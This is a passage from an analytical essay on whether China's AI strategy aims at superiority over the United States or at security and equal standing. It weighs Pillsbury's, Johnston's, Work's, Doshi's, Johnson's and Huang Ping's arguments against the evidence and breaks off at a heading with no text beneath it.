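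Pillsbury believes the plan comes from Chinese hawks, mostly military men, who study how kingdoms of the Warring States period brought down stronger rivals. Mattis (2015), in *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, summarises the rules they are said to follow, which are to lull the rival into complacency, win over its advisers, avoid encirclement, keep measuring relative strength and watch for shifts in shi. If Pillsbury is right, a Chinese diplomat who says his country only wants to catch up in AI is helping to keep Washington complacent.

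The motive for hiding such a plan is plausible, since admitting to it would invite tighter export controls. People in Beijing also still read the classics. Stevens notes that Xi has displayed two books of ancient stratagems on his bookshelf and echoed Sun Tzu's opening line about the importance of war, and that articles in the journal *China Military Science* show renewed interest in the old texts. In a favourable review of *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, the historian Arthur Waldron (2015) called the book popular rather than academic but "by and large accurate".

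Critics have mostly attacked Pillsbury's evidence. The Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in "Shaky Foundations", a 2019 article in *Survival*, that the book's sources do not support its claim of a secret plan. The China scholar Jude Blanchette had already checked some of the book's footnotes for *A Secret Plot by an Ancient Civilization to Take Over the World*. Pillsbury writes that he first saw the phrase "Hundred-Year Marathon" in a book by Liu Mingfu, a Chinese colonel, but Blanchette reports that the footnote leads to a newspaper article that mentions Liu's marathon once. Pillsbury also ranks a nationalist newspaper among the favourite news sources of Xi's inner circle, but the article he cites does not mention what Chinese leaders read.

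Blanchette checked a 2011 *People's Daily* article that Pillsbury quotes as a boast that China was becoming the West's equal. Pillsbury had taken the quotation from a website that translated only four sentences. In the original, the writer recalls the Opium War of 1840, when China could not hope for equal relations, and says that the West has now begun to look on China as an equal. Whatever the writer's motives, the passage fits a desire for equal standing better than a plan for dominance.

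Pillsbury also changes the meaning of Chinese terms. He translates *datong* (大同), the Confucian vision of a world in harmony, as "an era of unipolar dominance" without citing a source. He takes *wuwei*, the Daoist idea of acting without effort, to mean getting others to do your work. He describes *shi* as deceiving others into doing your bidding, waiting for the best moment to strike, resisting encirclement and something like the Force in *Star Wars*. Almost anything China does would fit one of these definitions. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Hundred-Year Marathon* finds the book's ancient history flimsy as well.

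Pillsbury's modern history is also weak where Mattis checked it. Pillsbury claims that Mao manipulated the United States into the opening to China in the early 1970s, starting with signals in 1969. But Richard Nixon had called in print for better relations with China in 1967, and on 1 February 1969, days after taking office, he told his staff to encourage the idea that his government was exploring a rapprochement. Mattis makes the much narrower claim that China probably exploited American eagerness once talks began.

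Johnston has also questioned whether American officials were as gullible as the theory requires. Pillsbury says that supporters of engagement, the policy of drawing China into trade and international institutions, expected patience to bring democracy without American pressure. Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, calls such accounts caricatures and quotes Bill Clinton's officials. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that political progress in China would be gradual and "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said that commerce was no substitute for a human rights policy. These officials may have been too hopeful, but they had not been deceived into thinking that democracy was certain.

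In the same article, Johnston questions whether China has a single attitude to the existing order. He finds that China strongly supports the rules on sovereignty and the United Nations, moderately supports those on trade, and opposes those on political rights. A country that wanted to replace the whole order would have less reason to defend parts of it, though these findings don't rule out a long-term plan.

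*Michael Pillsbury's China Nightmare* (McKinney, 2016) mocks the idea that a government needs a secret plan to want a strong, rich and respected country. Most governments want that. Pillsbury's evidence is weakest for the unusual part of his claim, which is that China has a coordinated plan to displace the United States and has hidden it for decades.

### Johnston's test on the Ming dynasty

Johnston does not believe in a peaceful China. His *Cultural Realism* (1995) asks whether China has a consistent strategic culture and, if so, whether it affected what governments did. He begins with the Seven Military Classics, which Song dynasty scholars compiled in the eleventh century. They are *The Art of War*, the *Wuzi*, the *Wei Liaozi*, the *Methods of the Sima*, the *Six Secret Teachings* of Tai Gong, the *Three Strategies* of Huang Shigong, and a set of questions and answers between a Tang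 emperor and his general.

Johnston checked whether the seven books agreed. He broke their arguments into claims about cause and effect, for example that attacking early makes the state safer, and noted which actions the writers connected with security. Then he compared how the books ranked three broad strategies: accommodation, defence and attack. If the rankings had differed widely, he would have had no single strategic culture to test.

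Johnston found two sets of ideas. The Confucian set puts accommodation first and treats war as a last resort, since a ruler who governs well will draw his neighbours to him of their own accord. The other set puts attack first because it assumes that conflict is normal, enemies are dangerous and force works. Johnston called it the parabellum view, after the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. The Chinese writers qualify this view with 权变, or adapting to circumstances, which means that a ruler should attack when he is strong, and defend himself or make concessions while he is weak.

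Both sets of ideas appear in the books, but Johnston concluded that the parabellum view had nearly all the influence on strategy. As Stevens quotes him, the Confucian ideas were mostly "not directly connected causally, to the security of the state". They supplied the language of righteous war, in which a virtuous ruler reluctantly punishes a wicked one.

Johnston then tested the result on the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which faced the Mongols on its northern border. He compared what officials recommended to the emperors with what the dynasty did. The advice mostly followed the parabellum ranking, and the use of force rose and fell with Ming strength. The Yongle emperor led five expeditions into Mongolia between 1410 and 1424. In 1449 the Mongols captured one of his successors in battle. Later rulers relied more on walls, and in 1571 the court made a peace that gave the Mongol leader Altan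 Khan titles and trade.

When Ming officials talked about benevolence in 1571, the dynasty no longer had the means for campaigns against the Mongols like those of 1410, so their words were weak evidence that it disliked war. If Chinese leaders followed the same pattern in AI, we could infer little from their mild language now, and their policy would harden as their position improved.

The pattern Johnston describes is not unique to China. European kings also justified their wars in religious terms and fought when they thought they could win. Johnston's work therefore supports the claim that there is a gap between words and strategy in China, but it does not support Pillsbury's idea that Chinese leaders have a special tradition of deceit.

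It is also unclear how much of the Ming record is due to culture. Johnston believes that officials learned to see the world this way and passed the habit on, but assuming that states fight when they are strong leads to nearly the same predictions without any reference to Chinese culture. The test covers only one dynasty and one frontier, so it can't show that the habit survived into the Communist era.

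### Encircling the cities with open-source AI

Mao's vocabulary is now used to discuss AI. Di Dongsheng, a deputy dean at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks to officials at the state planning commission and several ministries, published an essay on the competition with the United States in September 2025. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares American companies to Daoists in search of immortality, because they hope that a general-purpose model will suddenly become godlike. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. When Di visited a robotics company, he was most impressed by its café, where two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day.

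During the civil war, Mao's communists built up strength in the countryside before they took the cities, a strategy known as "encircling the cities from the countryside" (农村包围城市). Di sees a parallel in open-source AI. Chinese companies let the world use their models for free, developers and poorer countries adopt them, and the American companies that charge for closed models lose the monopoly they hoped for. He exaggerates when he says that all Chinese companies take the open path. ByteDance, for example, has kept its leading models closed.

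Di's account of the chip dispute follows the stages of protracted war, though he does not mention Mao's lectures. He says American pressure since 2017 forced China into a strategic retreat, and that China's refusal of the weakened chips Nvidia had designed for it showed that the two sides had reached a stalemate. He expects China will probably move to a counter-attack (战略反攻) within five years, but doesn't say whether that means China making enough chips for itself or taking customers from Nvidia.

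Di recommends more than self-sufficiency. He thinks the more than six billion people outside China and the United States will decide the contest, because whoever gets their data and money will improve fastest. He wants Beijing to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad, including home robots, surgical systems and even military systems, at a loss if necessary.

The methods Di recommends fit the application-first reading, but his goal is closer to the superiority reading. He titles the last part of his essay with a question about how to win, and says that Chinese technology companies are already catching up with and overtaking American ones across the board (全面赶超). He also thinks the United States is slightly ahead in AI and doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive. For him, winning would mean having the most users and revenue, which China could achieve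 without the world's best model.

The essay is better evidence of how Chinese scholars describe AI policy than of where the policy came from. Di writes that open source "objectively" has the effect of thwarting American companies, and that the result is "akin to" Mao's strategy. He is describing a resemblance he noticed after the companies had made their choices. He also urges the government to adopt a global plan, which suggests it did not already have the one he wants.

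### From old books to present policy

To predict China's AI policy from its strategic culture, an analyst has to show that leaders base their decisions on these ideas and do not merely quote them. Stevens thinks the classics matter but accepts that nobody can establish such a link under Xi, because outsiders cannot see how his government makes decisions. Quoting the classics is weak evidence that they shape policy. Blanchette points out that American officers study the Peloponnesian War, fought 2,400 years ago, and few people would predict Pentagon spending from Thucydides's history of it.

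The classics also give conflicting advice. A Chinese official who wanted to conceal a breakthrough in AI could quote Sun Tzu on looking weak. If he wanted to announce it, he could cite the *Wei Liaozi*, which describes strength so overwhelming that the enemy gives in on seeing it. The same book praises the army that moves first, so he could also use it to argue for racing ahead. An official who would rather spend money on hospitals and factories than on AI could cite the warning in Huang Shigong's book that a state with an impoverished people will collapse when attacked. In the *Methods of the Sima*, an honourable commander waits for the enemy to form up before he attacks. Raphals also traces a long Confucian tradition, outside the seven books, of criticising Sun Tzu for relying on deception. It began with the philosopher Xunzi in the third century BC.

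Another difficulty is that policy changes while the books stay the same. Stevens describes how the 1973 Arab-Israeli war convinced Chinese commanders that Mao's lightly armed infantry could not stop Soviet tanks, and how the 1991 Gulf War pushed them towards "assassin's mace" weapons, meant to offset American strengths. New military guidelines followed in 1980 and 1993. The planners could read Sun Tzu throughout this period, so his work can't explain why they changed their minds when they did.

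Pillsbury treats Chinese praise for America as a trick and the hostile remarks of hawks as the truth, so friendly and hostile statements both confirm his theory. A stricter follower of Sun Tzu might treat the hawks' boasts as a trick too. Suppose that China would speak modestly to foreigners nine times out of ten whether it sought superiority or was content with equality. A modest speech would then be no evidence of either aim, and anyone who took it as a sign of superiority would be relying on what they already believed.

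Pillsbury could answer that his rule is to trust the hawks, because they have sometimes known the leaders' minds better than the moderates did. Researchers could, in principle, test this rule by collecting what hawks and moderates predicted over thirty years and counting how often each group was right. A handful of correct predictions by the hawks is not enough, because people who regularly predict confrontation will sometimes be right by luck.

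Stevens makes a narrower claim that is easier to test. He argues that when China uses force, it prefers to strike first, by surprise and with overwhelming strength, and to withdraw once it has taught the enemy a lesson. The invasion of Vietnam in 1979, which lasted about a month, fits this well. But this way of fighting has no clear equivalent in AI, where a company that catches up does not then withdraw.

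## The view that parity is a step towards superiority

The more careful arguments that China sees parity as a step towards superiority rely on modern evidence rather than ancient books. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, inferred this aim from what the Chinese armed forces bought and built after 1991. Rush Doshi inferred it from Party documents, while Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, looked at programmes for AGI. William Hannas and two colleagues at CSET add that China may reach AGI without first catching up in large language models.

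### Work's five-part strategy

China's aim, as Work described it in *China’s Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview from October 2018, is to overcome technological inferiority, reach parity and then achieve superiority over the United States. He divided the strategy into five parts:

1. Industrial and technical espionage. China copies American designs, mostly by breaking into computer networks. Work cited a Pentagon study of fighter aircraft, which found that the two countries took about equally long over development and production engineering, but that stolen data saved China much of the time for research and prototypes.
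2. System destruction warfare. Chinese planners want to disable the sensors, communications and command networks that American weapons depend on.
3. Firing effectively first. China has built ballistic missiles that outrange American weapons, are hard to shoot down and need little visible preparation, so it could open a war with a large surprise attack.
4. Secret capabilities. China shows some weapons to deter the United States, such as a missile for sinking aircraft carriers, and hides others for use in a war.
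5. Artificial intelligence. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and use it to gain military superiority.

Espionage helps a weaker side catch up, and surprise attacks on networks help it fight a stronger opponent in the meantime. Only the part about AI is mainly about getting ahead.

Work and Greg Grant expanded the argument in *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security. They start with the 1991 Gulf War, when American guided weapons destroyed an Iraqi army that used Russian and Chinese equipment. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the waters around Taiwan, and China could not track them. Chinese military spending then rose by at least 620 percent in real terms by 2015, or about 11 percent a year.

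In this account, China began by looking for ways to beat a better-equipped opponent. Once it had rough parity in guided weapons and the networks that aim them, it could probably deter the United States from intervening near the Chinese coast. With superiority, the PLA would push American forces back to or beyond the second island chain, which runs through Guam.

Work and Grant reconstructed these phases in hindsight, and they concede that Chinese strategists "do not explicitly describe their aims in this manner". The purchases are good evidence that China wanted to keep the American navy away from Taiwan, but much weaker evidence for the last phase, because a country that only wanted to be safe from American intervention would have bought many of the same missiles.

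### Parity in 2018

In the interview, Work said that China had planned to catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and had probably done so already. He saw "broad parity" in computer vision, machine learning and natural language processing. China's next goal, he said, was to vault ahead by 2025 by concentrating on applications, and by 2030 it wanted to be the unchallenged leader. (The State Council's target for 2025 was more modest, with only some technologies at a world-leading level.)

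Work was less certain than this suggests. He also said it was hard to tell who was ahead, because armed forces hide AI inside weapons and command systems, and he advised Americans to "always assume you are losing the race". That assumption may be useful for military planning, but it is a poor basis for estimating a rival's progress.

By April 2021 Work was vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body to the US government, and his assessment had changed. According to Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* (2021), he told reporters that the commission did not believe China was ahead overall. It gave the United States the advantage in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China the advantage in data, applications and the ability to combine them all. Work thought China could catch up in algorithms within five to ten years (between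 2026 and 2031). If China was still that far behind in algorithms in 2021, it seems unlikely that it had parity in machine learning in 2018.

American companies have since led in large language models, and their lead in chips is much wider. Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000. Even at the higher figure for Huawei, American output would be 43 times as large.

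Work's expectation about applications has proved more accurate. In FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk judges that the United States is clearly ahead in the best models but that the comparison is less clear for adoption. Chinese models' share of the text that AI systems process worldwide rose from about 1 percent in 2025 to about 30 percent in 2026.

Work was wrong to say in 2018 that China had drawn level with the United States. We therefore don't have eight years of evidence about what China does after reaching parity, and his last phase is still a prediction.

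### Doshi's The Long Game

Doshi (2021) made the fullest scholarly case for the superiority reading in *The long game*, which he wrote before joining the Biden administration's National Security Council. He argues that China has pursued a grand strategy since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States as the leader first of Asia and then of the world. By grand strategy he means a deliberate plan that coordinates military, economic and political tools. He looks for three kinds of evidence: strategic ideas in authoritative texts, institutions able to carry them out, and behaviour that matches.

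Doshi's texts include memoirs, biographies and the daily records of senior officials. He collected many of them from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping websites. He gives most weight to formulas that express an agreed position within the Party. The highest-ranking is the Party line (路线), followed by the guideline (方针) and the policy (政策). He traces how these formulas change over time and admits that no single document contains the whole strategy. This approach makes his work much easier to check than that of Pillsbury, whose claim of a secret plan since 1949 Doshi considers overstated.

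Doshi starts from the idea that a dominant country controls others by forcing them, rewarding them or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising country first has to weaken this control over itself, which he calls blunting. It can then build the same kinds of control over its neighbours, and only then try to expand them worldwide.

| Period | Events that changed Beijing's view of American power | Strategy | Examples |
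| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1989–2008 | Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look more threatening | Blunt American power over China | Mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles; joining Asian organisations in order to slow them down |
| 2008–2016 | The financial crisis made it look weaker | Build a Chinese-led order in Asia | Aircraft carriers; the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank; the Belt and Road Initiative |
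| Since 2016 | Brexit, Trump's election and the West's response to the pandemic made it look as if it was in retreat | Expand globally | Overseas bases; leadership of international bodies; AI and other new technologies |

Chinese leaders discuss relative power in terms such as "multipolarity" and "the international balance of forces". Doshi, in *Excerpt from The Long Game*, calls these terms euphemisms for the balance of power between China and the United States. Deng advised keeping a low profile, but after the financial crisis Hu Jintao, then China's leader, revised this advice to stress "actively accomplishing something" (积极有所作为).

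Aircraft carriers illustrate how Doshi links policy to these estimates. China had put off building them because American forces could easily sink them and because they would alarm its neighbours. After 2008 it accepted both risks. The timing fits his theory, though China was also far richer in 2008 than in 1990 and may have been able to afford a navy it had always wanted.

Blunting fits both the superiority and equal-standing readings, because a country that only wanted to be left alone would do it too. In AI, the equivalent is China making its own chips. Building is better evidence for the superiority reading, since it means acquiring power over others. In AI, that might mean getting other countries to depend on Chinese models and then using that dependence against them. The growing use of Chinese models is evidence only of the first step, and companies looking for customers could have caused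 it without any state strategy.

Doshi applied his argument to AI in 2020 in testimony to a Senate committee, *The United States, China, and the contest for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. He quoted Xi as saying that AI, quantum information and biotechnology were gathering strength and that the next ten years would be decisive. He also quoted an apparently pseudonymous commentary on the website of *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School. According to the commentary, Britain gained an empire from the first industrial revolution, the United States gained its dominance from the next two, and China could take the lead in the fourth by "overtaking on the curve", as a runner passes another who slows down for a bend.

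The idea that leading in technology would bring world leadership comes mostly from commentaries like this one. Doshi said that Party officials were "generally guarded" about it, but that many commentators seemed to suggest that surpassing the United States in high technology would end American leadership and "presumably" begin Chinese leadership. He dropped such qualifications in his 2025 testimony to a House committee, *China as a Manufacturing Superpower*, where he said that China "aims to win" the fourth industrial revolution. His earlier wording was closer to the evidence, though spoken testimony has to be short.

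Doshi also quotes Lee Kuan Yew, the founder of modern Singapore, who knew China's leaders personally. Asked whether they seriously wanted to displace the United States as the leading power, Lee answered, "Of course. Why not?" But he also thought China might want to share the century with the United States as "co-equals", which almost exactly matches the equal-standing reading.

Doshi argues that China's aims depend on its estimate of American power, which is the part of his theory most useful for AI. If he is right, parity in AI would raise China's ambitions, because Beijing would take it as a sign of American decline. By the same logic, if the American advances of 2026 persuaded Beijing that the United States was getting stronger, China would become more cautious and go back to blunting. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026), Doshi answers scholars who think that China's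 aims are much more limited.

### An ambition in public

The State Council's public target for 2030 counts against a claim that often accompanies the superiority reading, that Chinese talk of catching up is meant to hide the real goal. So does the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a global leader in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still felt they were "doing the catching up".

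Public knowledge of the ambition would do little to weaken Doshi's and Work's arguments, since neither depends on the goal being secret. Work does expect China to conceal weapons. He says that Xi has told the armed forces to hide their sharpest ones, and that the United States did the same when it kept its stealth aircraft secret until 1989.

A country can want to lead in a technology without wanting to displace the United States. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Party knew where it was behind and was mobilising "to try to catch up and surpass us". He cited Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, but the published summary doesn't mention the United States or define how much progress would be enough.

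### Johnson on AGI as the centre of the plan

Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that China's spending on AI applications is not evidence against an interest in AGI. Most of the Chinese AI activity that outsiders see concerns factories, hospitals and offices, and Johnson thinks many of them wrongly conclude from this that Beijing cares little about AGI. He describes frontier research and widespread use as two "inseparable pillars" of one policy. Widespread use brings in money and public support, while research gives China advanced AI that no foreign government can cut off.

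His best example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is a computer vision specialist who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, which is clearly AGI in the strong sense. The state was funding this work two years before ChatGPT was released.

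The other local programmes are less clear. In 2023 the city of Beijing announced that it would pool computing power from several cloud providers, open up training data and explore new paths to 通用人工智能, including robots and brain-inspired systems. Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition that December for more than 120 companies. A competition in Anhui drew over 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies if they brought their projects to the province. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a programme covering five subfields.

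All of these came after ChatGPT, when the term "AGI" was in fashion. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles". Qian points out in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that the term is often just a business buzzword in China. A provincial official trying to attract investors has good reason to use it. Johnson can reply that BIGAI predates the fashion. Chinese technology programmes also often begin as local trials, so a national programme might look like this in its early years. Both replies are reasonable, but the second applies equally to local trials that never led to anything.

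Johnson's evidence about national policy has a more serious problem. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for both 通用大模型 and models for particular industries. In this contrast 通用大模型 means general-purpose large models, but Johnson concludes from the instruction that AGI had become part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". He also argues that the AI+ programme of August 2025 made AGI a national goal, citing its targets for smart devices and AI agents.

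High Capacity, the newsletter of Brookings Institution China specialist Kyle Chan, notes that AI+ doesn't refer directly to AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, identifies the March 2026 plan as the first major national document to use the term since a 2023 Politburo meeting. If that is correct, AI+ can't have made AGI an explicit goal seven months earlier.

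Johnson argues that AGI moved from an unstated aim to an explicit one, but his account is also inconsistent. He quotes the term 通用人工智能 (AGI) from the 2017 plan, then says that the policies of 2017 and 2018 did not use it. The term's use in later documents does not by itself show that the government had become more ambitious.

After Johnson wrote, the Five-Year Plan called for exploring paths to 通用人工智能. This is better evidence for his view than AI+ was, but it does not make AGI central to Chinese policy. The call takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum. Chan (2026) told a House committee the month after the plan's release that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

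### Company ambitions and state policy

Johnson also quotes Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, who said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Johnson takes this, together with DeepSeek's success, as a sign that the state now regards AGI as attainable. But Wu's company sells cloud computing, and his statement may have been aimed at customers and shareholders. Chinese laboratories may also mean something more modest by AGI. Most define it as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

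Johnson answers that companies and the state are less separate in China than this objection assumes. Under what the Party calls the "new national system" (新型举国体制), the government builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects firms to turn breakthroughs into products. Later events have helped his case. The Asia Society reports that DeepSeek, whose founder openly pursues AGI, is now partly state-owned and that its value rests partly on expected state support. A state that buys into such a company is at least comfortable with its goal, although it may mainly want a national champion whose models everyone can use.

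The staged debate in ChinaTalk found no concerted state push for AGI and no sign that Beijing was concentrating the country's resources on one. The excitement over DeepSeek had mostly led companies to add its models to existing products, from WeChat to air conditioners. Johnson could reply that this reflects the half of the policy that promotes wide use. But if spending on applications always counts as support for AGI, no amount of it could prove him wrong. To test his view, we would have to look separately at the frontier half, for example at how much scarce computing power the state reserves for training the largest models.

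### Another road to AGI through Wuhan

Large language models learn mainly from a fixed collection of text and other data. Some Chinese scientists think that real intelligence also needs experience, so they want AI to learn by acting in the world or in a close simulation of it. Developers would give the AI values to guide what it explores and keep it in line with the Party. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) argues that China is testing this approach to AGI in Wuhan and plans to extend it nationwide.

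In one half of the Wuhan project, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute and Huawei use a model called Zidong Taichu to supply AI services to the city's industry. In the other, an institute led by Peking University is building a "large-scale social simulator" (大型社会模拟器). One of its developers described a virtual society of millions of people, in which officials could try out policies before using them on real citizens. The hope is that helping to run the city will improve the AI, which will then help run the city better.

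If this worked, China could overtake the United States without catching up first. Its lag in language models and chips would be a poor guide to its distance from AGI, and people relying on the usual comparisons might not notice a Chinese lead until late. Hannas and his colleagues show that the idea has official support, since China's main science funding agency included related work in its 2025 AGI research guide. At least two earlier technology programmes that the government meant for the whole country also started in Wuhan.

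There is much less evidence that the approach works. Most of the figures from Wuhan are for customers, companies and computing capacity. The city's AI computing centre had reached 400 petaflops by September 2024, roughly equal to 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were released in 2022. Supporters would say that the approach needs less computing power, and BIGAI's slogan is "small data, big tasks". But no published test shows the simulator acquiring general abilities, and its planned uses, such as monitoring crowd movements, would be valuable to a city government even if the simulator never acquired them. The strongest Chinese models of 2026 are still large language models.

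The Wuhan case also overlaps with Johnson's. Zhu Songchun, who directs BIGAI, is chief scientist of the Peking University institute in Wuhan, and the simulator is based on his ideas. The two studies partly describe the influence of one well-connected scientist, so they shouldn't count as two independent signs of what the leadership wants.

### What China would do once level

If China sees parity as a step towards superiority, it would continue or increase its spending on the strongest models and chips after reaching parity. People who hold this view disagree on other points. Work expects the PLA to use better AI to drive American forces out of the western Pacific. He also thinks parity itself would be dangerous, because the United States might then stay out of a war over Taiwan.

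Doshi also expects that Beijing would conclude that American power was fading, drop its remaining caution and try to set the rules for AI worldwide, as part of displacing the United States as the leading power by 2049. Johnson predicts firmer government targets for computing power, model capability and the use of AI agents, followed by exports of AI that the Party has shaped. If the Wuhan system succeeds, Hannas and his colleagues expect Beijing to copy it in other cities.

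If China wanted superiority, it would have little reason to accept a binding arms control agreement that kept the two countries equal, unless it expected to fall behind again without one.

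## The view that China seeks security and equal standing

On the equal-standing view, China wants to catch up in AI so that no other country can cut off its access to technology or dictate to it, and it would gain little by pulling ahead. Huang Ping, an associate professor at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, made the plainest case for this aim in September 2025. He wrote that China did not need to win its AI competition with the United States, as long as it did not lose.

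### Huang Ping on not losing

Huang writes that America's goal is clearly to win, but that for China "not losing" (不输) would in substance be a win. The editor's summary in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, which includes an English translation of the essay, describes this as approximate parity in the most urgent areas. Huang's own goal is slightly more modest. He wants China to keep up with each new generation of American technology to avoid being left behind, but he warns against trying to match the United States in every sector, let alone overtake it. By his standard, China could succeed while trailing in some kinds of AI for years.

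Huang's main reason is that China is weak at the kind of invention a clear victory would require. He distinguishes going "from 0 to 1", or making something new, from going "from 1 to 10", or improving it and selling it on a large scale. China is good at the second, as it has shown with high-speed rail and electric cars. He blames its weakness at the first on a scholarly tradition that valued useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. That explanation is very broad, but he also has evidence from two years of fieldwork at research institutes and companies around Shenzhen and in the provinces near Shanghai. People there mostly rated Chinese technology as middling, with clear gaps in advanced chipmaking, industrial software and precision instruments.

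Huang also believes that the competition has reached a stalemate (相持), in which the United States can't stop China's progress in applying AI and China can't soon overtake American general-purpose models and chip designs. Di Dongsheng describes a stalemate too, but expects a Chinese counter-attack to follow. Huang predicts only a long tug-of-war, in which he thinks resilience may count for more than breakthroughs.

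Huang also thinks that aiming for victory could do harm. Worry about foreign chokepoints has drawn money into basic research that never gets beyond academic papers, even though export controls block products, not scientific knowledge. Technological nationalism hurts China more than the United States, because foreign governments are more willing to exclude Chinese AI than American AI on security grounds. Huang would rather China open up to foreign partners, even if other countries did not reciprocate, than try to make everything at home.

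Aiming for a draw fits awkwardly with the stakes Huang describes. He calls AI the "operating system" of future society and says that the winner may decide how the world's economy and politics work. He favors a draw because he thinks China can't expect a decisive win any time soon. That is a reason for a weaker China to seek a draw, but we can infer less from it about what a stronger China would want. A reader in Beijing who accepted it in 2025 could change their mind by 2030 if Chinese laboratories had begun to produce original breakthroughs.

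Huang is in his late thirties and is also deputy director of a policy institute in Shenzhen. Neither job allows him to speak for the government. Much of his essay is a complaint about official priorities, and he urges the government to aim lower, so he presumably thinks it is aiming higher than he recommends. The Five-Year Plan that followed six months later called for storming fortified positions, which suggests that the government was indeed aiming higher.

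The essay does show that a Chinese academic can argue in print for stopping short of victory. Others hold similar views about China's role in the world. In *What Does China Want?*, the podcast host Kuo (2025) quotes Da Wei, who directs a security research centre at Tsinghua University, as saying that China is not very eager to replace the United States as the leading country. Da also said that China lacked the capability to do so. Like Huang's, his remark leaves open what China would want if it had more power.

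### Twelve thousand articles and three phrases

*What Does China Want?* (2025), by Kang, Wong and Chan, uses China's official texts to examine the belief, common in both American parties, that China hopes to replace the United States as the dominant power and expand its territory. It concludes that China is a status quo power, meaning one that broadly accepts the existing order, and that its leaders worry more about stability at home than about influence abroad.

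They drew on the *People's Daily*, the Party journal *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. The data included about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. They used software to help track how official language changed over time, then read passages to see what the words meant in context. Macikenaite's *Text-as-data Approach for China Studies* reviews research of this kind and concludes that computers can support human interpretation but not replace it. Software can find every use of a phrase, but researchers have to judge whether the phrase expresses an ambition.

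Kang and his co-authors concentrated on three phrases:

- **"Struggle" (斗争).** Foreign analysts often hear this as a call to confront the West. The study found that it mostly refers to problems at home, such as corruption, poverty and poor governance, according to a reader's review on Sinica.
- **"Rise of the East, decline of the West" (东升西降).** The authors treat this as a description of how power is shifting, and not as a goal.
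- **"No intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国).** Xi often adds this assurance after the phrase about East and West, but foreign commentators usually leave it out.

"Struggle" had both domestic and foreign uses long before Xi. Brookings' *Douzheng* notes that Deng used the word only twice in his speech to the 1982 Party congress, once about modernising China and once about opposing "hegemonism" abroad.

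In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *What China Doesn’t Want*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) counted only 32 *People's Daily* articles that contained the phrase about East and West, fewer than one a month since Xi took it up in 2021. They also found that in the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, he most often paired the country with ideas such as engagement, cooperation and development. They closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English, and found no stated desire to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

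Kang and colleagues describe China's aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited. A 2011 government white paper listed the country's core interests, including political stability, sovereignty, territorial integrity, the Party's rule and economic development. They find that the list hasn't changed under Xi, and that most of the concerns behind it go back to the Qing dynasty. In 1895, for example, a Qing negotiator told Japan that Taiwan could not be given away.

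The claim that these aims are limited rests partly on how China has handled its borders. China today covers about 9.4 million square kilometres, compared with 13 million for the Qing empire at its largest, and Beijing does not claim most of the difference. It gave up more than 500 square kilometres to North Korea in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. According to the study, China's claims stayed the same or shrank as disputes were settled, even as its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Many theories of international relations predict instead that a state will want more as it grows stronger.

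China's record on treaties is the best evidence in the study, because it concerns conduct as well as words. But the concessions in the *Foreign Affairs* essay all date from 2000 or earlier, when China was much weaker, so they show that it could compromise before its rise. China has since kept to the treaties containing those concessions, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than a new concession would be.

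The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported the findings approvingly to foreign audiences in *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025). This approval doesn't show that China's aims are limited, because a government that wanted its rivals to relax would also welcome such a study.

### The 2026 letters

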